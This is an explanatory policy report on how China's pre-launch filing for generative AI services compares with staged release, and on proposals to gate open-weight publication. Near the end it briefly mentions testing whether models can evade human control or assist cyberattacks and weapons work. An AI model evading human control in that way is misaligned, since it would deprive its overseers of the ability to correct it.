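# Release practices of Chinese AI labs under state pre-launch filing requirements

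## The labs, the rules and what staged release means

Before offering a generative AI service such as a chatbot to the public in China, a company must assess the service for security and then let officials test it. Chinese companies also publish many of the world's strongest open-weight models. A model's weights are the billions of trained numbers that determine how it responds. Once a company posts them online, anyone with enough computing power can download, run and alter the model. Officials can order a chatbot offline, but they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

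Oddly, the strictest check appears to fall on releases that the state could reverse anyway, while labs keep publishing open weights, which it cannot recall. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks officials are allowing this knowingly. Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so Webster infers that it did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, three of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, as an unacceptable risk. The releases also bring benefits that a government would want. They put Chinese technology into workflows abroad, help startups attract money and staff, and undercut the prices of American rivals. In a July 2026 speech Xi Jinping called for open source and, in the same list, for security and controllability, which Webster reads as a tension that the leadership has not yet settled.

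If Beijing did not block a release, we can infer that officials tolerated it, but not whether they tested the weights or what they tested for.

### The five labs

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek describes itself as a research team exploring artificial general intelligence with an open-source approach. It offers a chat app and sells pay-per-use access through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. It earns money from other businesses, and a popular free model can bring customers to its cloud.

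Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi, which is strongest at coding and at long tasks that use software tools. It sells subscriptions and API access and has sought a share of the revenue of outside companies that host its models. Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. It sells API access and installs models for businesses. MiniMax, in Shanghai, sells consumer apps for chatting with AI characters and making video, as well as API access to its M-series models. It raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

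Some of these companies have only recently made a habit of releasing open models. Moonshot kept its models mostly closed until 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, and MiniMax also moved to open models that year. Alibaba withheld the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model, then published those of the Qwen 3.8 "Max" version. Webster guesses that Alibaba withheld the Qwen 3.6 weights for commercial reasons, since a company with a large cloud business can serve a model itself and wants to keep customers on its cloud.

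American export controls limit the advanced chips that smaller labs can buy, and a company short of chips struggles to serve a popular model while it trains the next one. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model on their own hardware, so the company has to serve less of the demand itself. This incentive for open release has nothing to do with safety, and it discourages one obvious precaution, which is to host a new model alone for a while before releasing the weights.

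Chinese models are widely used. Hugging Face (2026), the main site from which developers download open models, found in March that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year, more than those of any other country. Download counts are a rough measure, because automated systems repeatedly fetch the same small models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported on traffic through OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the week to 22 November 2026, and the six Chinese models among its top nine processed 111 trillion of them. A year earlier, the platform's total weekly traffic was about 7 trillion tokens, and only one Chinese model was in the top nine. These figures don't measure market share, because they leave out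 the labs' own APIs, consumer apps, private installations and models that people run on their own machines.

Many developers also build on these models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported over 300,000 by August. The two counts may not use the same definition, but either way, a flaw in a published Qwen model can end up in products whose makers have never dealt with Alibaba.

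### Open weights, hosted services and open source

A *hosted service* is a model that people reach through its operator's app, website or API. The model stays on the operator's machines, so the operator can read the traffic (within the law and its own privacy terms), block a user, add a filter, quickly replace the model or switch it off.

An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) place it on a gradient from fully closed models to fully open-source ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Few companies publish that much. Outsiders with the weights can test how a model behaves and retrain it, but without the data they cannot see what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch. Chinese companies and officials often say "open source" when they mean only open weights.

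After publication, a developer controls how a model is used mostly through its licence. Licences loosened in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast DeepSeek's V3, whose terms limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, with R1, which came out a month later under the permissive MIT licence. The revenue-sharing terms of 2026 partly reverse this loosening. A licence can make a law-abiding cloud company pay, but it does little to stop someone who wants to write malware on a private server.

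A model can be both open-weight and hosted, and the host need not be the developer. If an American cloud company downloads Moonshot's Kimi and sells access to it, that company can monitor and withdraw its copy, but Moonshot and Chinese regulators cannot.

### Staged release and its four jobs

In a *staged release*, a developer widens access to a model in steps and uses what it learns at each step to decide on the next. A hosted model might go first to the company's staff, then to invited testers, then to paying customers and finally to everyone.

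The standard example of staged release is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI built in 2019. It was weak by present standards, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. In February the company published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile, OpenAI watched for misuse, and outside researchers studied how credible readers found the output, how extremists might adapt the model and how well software could detect machine-written text. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, when it released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters. Two researchers from Brown University had already trained and published their own copy.

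OpenAI later made this a general policy called *iterative deployment*. The developer releases gradually stronger systems and uses what it learns from each one to decide how to build and release the next. The reasoning is that tests before launch miss problems, because testers cannot think of everything that millions of users will try, and that it is better to find those problems with a weaker model and fewer users.

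Staged release is supposed to do four jobs:

1. **Limit early exposure.** If the model has a dangerous flaw, a few thousand people meet it before many millions do.
2. **Teach the developer before use is wide.** Logs, complaints and deliberate attacks by testers reveal faults while there is still time to fix them. This works only if the developer can see how people use the model and leaves enough time between steps to act.
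3. **Keep the power to withdraw.** The developer can pause, restrict or remove a model that turns out worse than expected.
4. **Give society time to adapt.** Schools, banks, software maintainers and lawmakers learn what the model can do and adjust before everyone has it.

GPT-2's staged release did three of these jobs to a fair degree but did not allow withdrawal. Each version was a public download, so OpenAI could have stopped the sequence at any step but could not have taken back a version it had already published. Any staged release of weights can also be stopped partway but ends in a step that cannot be undone, whether the developer begins with smaller models, hosts the model for a month first or gives the files to a few trusted partners. The stages therefore protect people only from what is still unpublished. The copy from Brown shows a further limit, which is that one developer's delay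 helps only until someone else publishes an equivalent model.

Delay alone also has limited benefits. While a model waits three months for approval, the public is not exposed to its risks, but its developer learns nothing about real users. Unless outsiders can examine the model during that time, society is no better prepared for its release.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, which it defines as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will assess open-weight release and hosted service separately, because once it releases a model's weights, it has less control over how people use the model and the safety filters on its servers no longer apply. DeepSeek will test every model meant for open release without those filters.

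The policy sorts models into three tiers, separately for each kind of risk, by comparing them with other companies' models:

| Tier | Where the model stands | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Stricter safeguards, tests without filters, approval by an internal ethics committee, and consideration of staged release |
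| L3 | Level with or above the frontier | An analysis that shows a documented safety margin, as well as the committee's approval |

According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek undertakes only to consider staged release. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal and product teams among others, and it brings in outside experts when it sees a need. The ceiling of the least demanding tier rises each time a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, so a model that needs committee approval now might not need it later. The policy is too new to have a track record, and 刘 doubts whether companies will keep promises of this kind when safety and revenue conflict.

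### What the state requires

The state's check is older and mandatory. Since 15 August 2023, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have governed chatbots and similar services open to the public in China. Article 17 requires any such service that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment covering its training data, outputs and safeguards. The company first assesses its own service, and then the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, tests it with its provincial offices before launch. The whole procedure is usually called the generative AI filing, or just the filing.

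A service must pass the filing before it opens to the public, but most of what staged release is meant to achieve happens after that. The two might still overlap a good deal, since a regulator that can refuse a launch can also demand fixes, and one that licenses a running service can shut it down. So which of the four jobs does the filing do, and for which releases? The type of release matters as much as the job, because the same DeepSeek model can reach people through the company's own app in China, a download from Hugging Face, an app built for users abroad, or the servers of a Chinese city government running its own copy. Different people could monitor or withdraw the model in each case, and for the download there may be no one who can.

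## How an AI service gets through China's filing process

Two articles of the Interim Measures determine who has to file. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes both in its English text of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 2, the rules apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. So a lab can train a model, test it and let its whole staff use it without filing. Article 2 doesn't mention the publication of weights.

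Article 17 narrows the group again by requiring a security assessment, and the algorithm filing that goes with it, only for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The regulations don't define the phrase, and officials apply it well beyond the social networks and news apps it seems to describe. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British systems, reports that in practice the phrase covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and APIs that ordinary users can reach.

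The requirement to file before launch rests more on official practice than on the wording of Article 17, which doesn't contain the word "before." For the filing, the article points to rules that the CAC wrote in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or news story in an app. Those rules give a provider ten working days from the start of the service to file. Officials nevertheless treat the filing as a condition of launch, so a company can't rely on those ten days. According to Pi and colleagues, a company that skips the filing risks a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible.

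### What the final text dropped

The CAC's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, three months before the final version, was stricter. Article 6 explicitly required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC before serving the public, with no exception for services with little influence on opinion (*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023).

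The draft also seemed to cover research. In the English translation, it applied to the research and development of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence is looser and can also be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. Under the broader reading, the rules would have applied to a company as soon as it started work on a model. The final text resolved the ambiguity by exempting research and internal use outright.

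No developer could have met some of the draft's requirements. Generated content had to be "true and accurate", although language models regularly produce false statements, and providers had to ensure that their training data was accurate too. The final text requires only effective measures to improve the accuracy of both. The draft gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden output, whereas the final text requires prompt correction and sets no deadline. The CAC also dropped a separate duty to collect users' real identities and the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Providers can still be fined under other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

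The final text is less strict for developers, but removing the word "before" made little difference to chatbots because officials later introduced a pre-launch check.

### From the first form to the public list

A Beijing startup that wants to open its chatbot to the public must go through two filings, one after the other, which Chinese lawyers call a dual registration system. The best account of the process is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by a pseudonymous contributor, Bit Wise. Bit Wise read the official documents and, between April and June 2024, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

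The startup begins with the algorithm filing, which it completes on a CAC website. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the employee responsible for the algorithm, a letter of commitment, and the record that shows its website or app complies with local rules. It describes the product, how users reach each function, the number of monthly users and the protections for minors. It also writes a self-assessment on a CAC template. Pi and colleagues list seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Two are for generative AI, one for companies that serve users directly and the other for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu filed its Ernie model under both, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products.

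The forms require some detail. According to *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Matt Sheehan's study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the CAC's user manual shows that the regulator asks for all the open-source and self-built datasets on which the company trained the algorithm, and whether the data includes biometric features or personal identities. Even so, Bit Wise's sources describe this stage as relatively easy and largely a formality.

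It seems that most generative AI services in the algorithm registry had stopped at that first stage by the end of 2025, or were still waiting at the second. The registry held 5,822 entries by November 2025, and Pi and colleagues classed about two-thirds of them, some 3,900, as generative AI services. Only 748 services had completed the heavier second filing by the end of the year. A company may enter several algorithms for one service, which would explain part of the gap, but 76% of registrants had only one entry.

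An entry in the algorithm registry also reveals little about any particular model. DeepSeek's first entry, for example, appeared in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous.

A chatbot for the public has to go on to the generative AI filing. The startup deals with the CAC's Beijing office, and Bit Wise lists five documents that it must attach:

- a security self-assessment report, in which the company sets out its own checks;
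- the service agreement that users accept;
- the rules that the company gave to the people who labelled its training data;
- a list of keywords that the service blocks;
- the set of questions with which the company tested the model.

Then the startup creates test accounts for officials to use the chatbot before the public does. If they don't like the answers, the startup fine-tunes the model, training it further on selected examples, and the officials try again. This can take several rounds. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a keyword list works only where the startup runs the service.

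The CAC doesn't publish its test questions. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content security comes first, which in China mainly means keeping politically and socially forbidden material out of the answers. Companies can prepare using a national standard that took effect in 2025, which describes the checks they should run on themselves.

Beyond this point the accounts conflict. Some of Bit Wise's sources thought provincial offices run their own tests, and others thought they only forward the papers to the central CAC. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC hands the testing to outside agencies, but couldn't name any. The sources also disagreed on whether a company applies for the heavier filing or waits until the CAC asks for it. Practice may differ from province to province, and it kept changing during the interviews. Two years later, Pi and colleagues still described repeated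 consultation and testing with local offices, a practice with no explicit basis in law.

Once officials are satisfied with a service, they add it to a public list. Provincial offices announce new filings as they complete them. On 28 October 2026, for example, Beijing added six services, bringing the city's total to 325 (Qianlong, *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026). About every two months, the central CAC combines the local results into a national announcement.

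The startup receives a filing number and can open the chatbot to everyone. The latest national announcement, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires it to show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page. Users can therefore see which filed model an app runs on, but not how that model did in the tests.

### After launch

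The startup's obligations continue for as long as the chatbot runs. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model (for instance by retraining) and report the content to the authorities. If it finds people using the service illegally, it must warn them or restrict or end their access, and it must also keep records and report the activity. Article 15 requires a channel for public complaints. Article 19 requires the company to explain its training data and algorithms when inspectors ask. If it refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can suspend the service under Article 21.

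Bit Wise reports signs that officials and providers stay in regular contact after launch, much as they do with online platforms that carry users' posts. Through this contact, the CAC can act on what it learns from a running service. Staged release has the same purpose, but in China the regulator decides what counts as a problem.

A provider must also report changes to its filed information within ten working days. Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported on 15 July that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed the filing along with six other services that run on phones. In November, a headline beside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reported another completed filing that extended the features to Apple's tablets and laptops. At least in this case, the filing seems to cover a service on particular kinds of device, not the underlying technology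 wherever it runs.

Judging by the announcements, companies rarely change their filings. For September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings and one changed filing, while AI companies were frequently updating their models. Either most updates don't count as changes to the filed information, or companies aren't reporting them.

The CAC also looks for products that break the rules. In July 2026 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against abuses of AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. At the end of June, the national lists contained a combined total of fewer than 1,600 filed services and registered applications. Unless the CAC counted the same product many times, at least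 12,000 of the products in the campaign were on neither list. Some may not have needed to file, but the number suggests that not everything on the Chinese market has passed a test first.

### Applications that use a filed model

Most companies that offer an AI feature send their users' questions to someone else's model through an API instead of training their own. If that model has already completed the filing, the company offering the feature only needs to register its application with the local CAC office. Registration is simpler than filing. According to Pi and colleagues, it mainly creates a record for supervision and involves no substantive approval beforehand.

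| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Providers of recommendation, generative and similar algorithms that can influence the public | Providers of generative AI services open to the public | Providers of applications that call a filed model |
| What officials do | Check online forms and a self-assessment | Review further documents and test the model, often in several rounds | Record the application |
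| Total | 5,822 entries (November 2025) | 1,245 services (31 October 2026) | 955 applications (31 October 2026) |

This saves much duplicated work, but it assumes that a model which behaved well in its maker's chatbot will also behave well in other companies' products. That may not hold, because a tutoring app and a companion app can give the same model very different instructions, and the officials who tested the original chatbot saw neither. However, the two-month count ending in October 2026 included a filing for a service that imitates human interaction, so the CAC seems to put some unusual uses through the full procedure.

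### How long it takes and how many get through

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance for applicants had cut the average filing time to two months, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The average presumably leaves out any company that gave up. Anyone planning a launch would also want to know the longest waits, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to decide.

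The national totals are easier to follow. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reported the CAC's counts for 2023 and 2024. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gave the count for March 2025 and named DeepSeek and Ernie Bot among the filed services. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gave the count for December 2025. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gave the August 2026 total, and subtracting the new entries in that announcement gives the figures for the end of June.

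| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | |
| August 2024 | 188 | |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Officials accepted about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. They accepted 48 in January and February 2026 combined, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and almost three times as many in September and October. Registered applications grew even faster, more than doubling between the end of 2025 and October 2026.

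More applicants, more staff or lighter checks could each have produced this rise, and the totals don't show which did. In August 2024 Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, promised to streamline the filing and reduce companies' costs. Around the same time, one of Bit Wise's lawyers said the agency was struggling with the volume and considering a system in which only high-risk models would go through the thorough version of the filing. The CAC had already relaxed its checks on data exports that spring, partly because it couldn't keep up with applications.

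Local governments also have reasons to want more filings. Shenzhen pays companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, and Beijing's officials announced in February that their city led the country in filings. If the offices that test a chatbot also take credit for its success, they have a motive to help the company pass. They could give better advice on fixing the model, or they could test it less strictly.

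### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy differ on whether this system only records what companies offer, as registration does, or lets the state decide what they may offer, as licensing does. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that lawyers had seen many AI firms merely register their security assessments with local CAC offices, without having to obtain a licence before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat the filing as something closer to licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

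On paper, Zhang has the better case. Chinese authorities run similar filing systems for construction projects, published books and even car colours, and Sheehan himself notes that these systems are meant to create a record and are explicitly not licences. The 2022 rules cited in Article 17 allow a company to file after it has started providing a service. The Interim Measures deal with permits separately, in Article 23, which requires providers to obtain one where another law demands it. They list no grounds for rejecting a filing.

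The lawyers' comments to Bit Wise support Sheehan. The filing is more than a record, because a complete set of papers isn't always enough to get a number. Officials hold back their acceptance until a model's answers improve, so companies retrain, sometimes repeatedly. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail. A company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies might repeat this for a long time, and for a startup with salaries to pay, an endless process is about as bad as a refusal.

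Pi and colleagues also class the Chinese system as pre-market approval. They contrast it with Britain, where government departments describe their own algorithms in a public register and no regulator reviews the entries or can delay a tool that is missing from it. They add that some Chinese app stores now require an algorithm registration number before they list a new app, so failing to complete even the lighter filing can keep a product off the market.

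The two views partly concern different procedures. Zhang's description fits algorithm filing and application registration quite well, and together those cover far more products than the generative AI filing does. It doesn't fit a new public chatbot with its own model, at least not since 2024.

The lawyers' evidence has weaknesses. There were only a few of them, they spoke anonymously, and their clients were companies that felt they needed legal help. Sheehan also commented on a draft of the article that weighs his claim against Zhang's. But several people knew first-hand about the test accounts and repeated retraining, and these practices would seem to have little purpose if officials could not reject a filing. For a public chatbot, "a licence in practice" is the better description.

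Because the licence is informal, officials can change their requirements without changing the law. The CAC already has the accounts and leverage it would need to test every chatbot on whether it will help with cyberattacks. It could also drop a test without telling anyone, and companies would have little basis for objecting.

### What the CAC doesn't publish

The CAC lists only the services that completed the filing, so outsiders can't tell how many companies applied, how many gave up or what officials asked them to change. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. This estimate can't show how often officials reject a model because, as Bit Wise notes, academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public.

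It's also unclear how well officials can judge what they receive. When the CAC was setting up the algorithm registry, representatives of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to its officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sheehan cites. Regulators have had several years of practice since then, but Pi and colleagues still doubt whether regulators can fully verify the detailed submissions they now demand. The public lists don't help either, because a chatbot that needed six rounds of retraining gets the same kind of entry as one that passed at the first attempt.

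## The case for relying on state checks before release

To get a chatbot through the filing, a Chinese startup has to let outsiders question it, retrain the model if they dislike the answers, and wait for permission to launch. A company that releases a model in stages does something similar, except that it picks its own testers and decides when to move to the next stage. The substitution argument is that the filing may therefore serve the same purpose as staged release, so a Chinese lab may not need a cautious rollout of its own.

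Hogue-Spears (2026) comes closest to making this case in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who has written a book on AI in China, starts with the United States, where the government put together a check on models with dangerous hacking abilities within a month in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give them access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. Two weeks after the ban began, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners until 9 July at the government's request.

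China, by contrast, published its requirements in 2023, and companies can plan for them. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect. In another article, *China’s AI rules decide launch dates. Europe’s will too*, Hogue-Spears attributes this speed to the moderation and security review that Baidu had built over years for its search engine.

Being predictable doesn't make the filing a substitute for staged release, though. For that, four further things have to be true.

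### Four premises

Someone other than the developer has to test the product before the public gets it. Bit Wise's description of the test accounts supports this, and Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, adds that Chinese companies face far heavier vetting of their training data and models than anything in Trump's order. He also thinks the regulators have improved since 2022, when they had only a crude understanding of algorithms. They have since spent years meeting companies, writing test procedures and reviewing the results, and he now finds their enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable".

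The outside tester also needs the power to refuse a release. Sheehan claims in his Carnegie Endowment (2024) study that officials withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. According to his later article, some companies waited several months to learn whether they could launch, while others looked at the requirements and switched from generative AI to industrial applications. In a staged release, the hardest decision is not to take the next step. A company that has just paid for an expensive training run is badly placed to make that decision because it has money to recover, and an official does not.

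The third premise is that the duty applies to every firm. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls registration "a survival condition" because an unregistered model cannot legally operate on the Chinese market. The requirement covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, but within that market a company can't lawfully gain an advantage by skipping the check.

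Voluntary policies don't have this property. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how one was weakened and others had still not been published. A frontier safety policy names dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and says what the developer will do if a model acquires them. Anthropic published the first in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate, citing collective action problems, since a company that pauses alone loses its position while its competitors carry on. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such policies. When the paper was written, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is also voluntary.

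The best argument for the state's check is probably that it makes every company wait, so none loses ground to the others by waiting. The excuse that Anthropic gave then applies only to foreign competitors.

Finally, supervision has to continue after launch, because much of what staged release teaches comes from real use. Bit Wise's signs of regular contact and the CAC's campaign against non-compliant products, which Hogue-Spears cites, both suggest that it does. A contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, suspects a lab that found a dangerous ability in its own model would tell regulators and seek informal approval before release, for fear of a crackdown. If so, officials may have some influence even over releases that the filing doesn't cover. This is a guess, however, and outsiders can't check it.

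Even if all of this is right, there is no stage between the officials' test accounts and the general public. A chatbot can open to everyone on the day it gets its filing number. If it does, the developer and the CAC learn from a full launch rather than from the smaller one a staged release would have allowed.

### What the defenders would add

None of these writers argues that the current filing makes a developer's own precautions unnecessary. The full argument that state checks can replace those precautions combines premises that the writers use for narrower purposes.

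Hogue-Spears says the Interim Measures regulate the service, not the model. For a Chinese model with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, he expects Beijing to extend the filing by requiring companies to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities. He also expects officials to control changes more tightly after a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, and to set conditions on who may have access. Access would likely go first to government agencies and trusted institutions, then to users registered under their real names through a monitored API, and finally to consumers in a weaker version. This would be a staged release in which the state decides on the steps, using a procedure that companies already know.

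Zhang and colleagues would build on the filing, which already requires documents and tests, by adding one item to each. A company would have to maintain a frontier safety policy that names several thresholds beyond its current model's abilities, and the model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, for example those developed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They propose this because the present requirements mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security problems. They also admit that such policies catch only dangers that someone has thought of and can measure. The related post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* presents the proposal as modest, because Beijing already has the tools to make safety policies compulsory.

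Sheehan mostly argues that strict rules and fast technical progress can coexist, and he doesn't want Washington to copy China's rules. In July, his *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommended that the two countries share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control, and called frontier safety research a relatively new field in China. This recommendation suggests he doesn't think the CAC's tests already cover these capabilities.

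The case therefore depends mostly on the premise about testing, and in particular on its unstated assumption that officials test for the dangers that staged release is supposed to catch. If they tested only for forbidden political content, their veto, the universal duty and the supervision after launch would enforce censorship, and a model that writes malware would still get its filing number.

The argument would fail if filed services repeatedly passed the officials' tests and then readily helped outside testers with cyberattacks or weapons. One such case wouldn't be enough, since staged release also lets some flaws through. A single confirmed case of the CAC delaying a launch because of a model's hacking ability would strengthen the argument considerably. Such a case may exist, but the CAC doesn't publish its objections.

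### Gating the weights as well

Better tests would still not cover downloaded models, because people can run them without using the service that officials approved. Several Chinese scholars accept this and conclude that the state should also decide which weights a company may publish.

Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Gu Lingyun of Peking University worried there that nobody can recall published weights, and that neither developers nor regulators can see where modified copies go. The only check that counts is therefore the one before publication. A lab isn't ideally placed to make that check, because it benefits from open release while the harm would mostly fall on others.

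At the same roundtable Chen Bing, of Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

| Technology | What the state would require |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose open-source technology | A regulatory filing |
| Strategic and frontier open-source technology | Security assessment and substantive export controls |
| Core technology that bears on national security | In principle no open release, or a limited one within a strictly controlled scope |

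Huang Li, whose research was funded by a major national social science project, proposes a *negative list* of what companies may not publish. According to Cheung and Wang, it would cover any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published parameters could help someone find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Companies could presumably still publish everything else.

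The two schemes would sort some models differently. Chen classifies technologies by strategic importance, and the export controls in the middle tier suggest that the scheme is meant to keep valuable know-how in China as well as prevent harm. Huang classifies models by what an attacker could do with them. A very strong general model that had somehow learned nothing useful about weapons or hacking would go to security review under Chen's scheme but would not be on Huang's list. A small, specialised biology model might be on Huang's list even if it looked unimportant to Chen's reviewers.

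Huang's cyber criterion also needs a threshold. A model that can fix bugs can usually find them too, so a literal reading would forbid open release of almost any good coding model, including most of the models that made Chinese labs popular with developers. DeepSeek's comparison with rival models is one way to set a threshold, though it would shift as those models improve.

The scholars who favour tiers mostly want to keep the lower ones open. In *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (2026), Zhang Huibin, one of these scholars, and Xu Lei describe publication as a way around limits on computing power and a help to domestic chipmakers, and they want to turn open weights into infrastructure that everyone can use. There is also a security argument for openness. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. Tiers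 are supposed to preserve these benefits and restrict only the most dangerous models.

As of August 2026, all this was under discussion among legal scholars and in state media, but no law contained the tiers. In late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV explained the reasoning for them to a general audience. The export registration in force since October 2026 is relevant to Chen's middle tier, but whether it covers published weights is a separate question.

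### How a gate for weights could fail

ChinaTalk published scenarios of how such a check might work, using a fictional Z.ai model as capable as Mythos. In one, ministries and state companies such as the electricity grid operator get the model first, so they can look for vulnerabilities in their own systems. Large technology companies get it two months later, and other Chinese firms some months after that. The public gets an API and a weakened open model. Of the four contributors who gave odds, three rated this scenario the most likely or tied for most likely, at 45% to 65%. The fourth thought Beijing would more likely keep the model secret. These are informed guesses, and they predate the export registration.

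In the scenario, no official wants to answer for what happens after release, so the evaluation drags on until the gap with American models becomes embarrassing. A company's caution is limited because it loses customers if it delays too long, but an official may lose nothing by delaying.

Some also doubt that China needs a permanent check before release. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. ChinaTalk replies that terrorists or criminal syndicates could get enough hardware. Webster points out that officials could demand milder remedies than a ban, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data or training the model to refuse. He also suggests that officials may feel they have time, because the leading Chinese open models were roughly six months behind the American ones and the Americans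 would probably run into any new danger first. Beijing could then stop individual releases when it had to. But to stop the right one in time, somebody would have to examine each strong model before its weights went online, which is most of what a permanent check would require.

The case for state checks before release rests on the fact that published weights cannot be recalled, which almost nobody disputes. It also assumes that officials can identify dangerous weights before publication, which they may not be able to do. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities, some of these judgments will be wrong, and that a dangerous model let through by a badly set threshold will spread worldwide. Because the weights cannot be recalled, such a mistake would be permanent.

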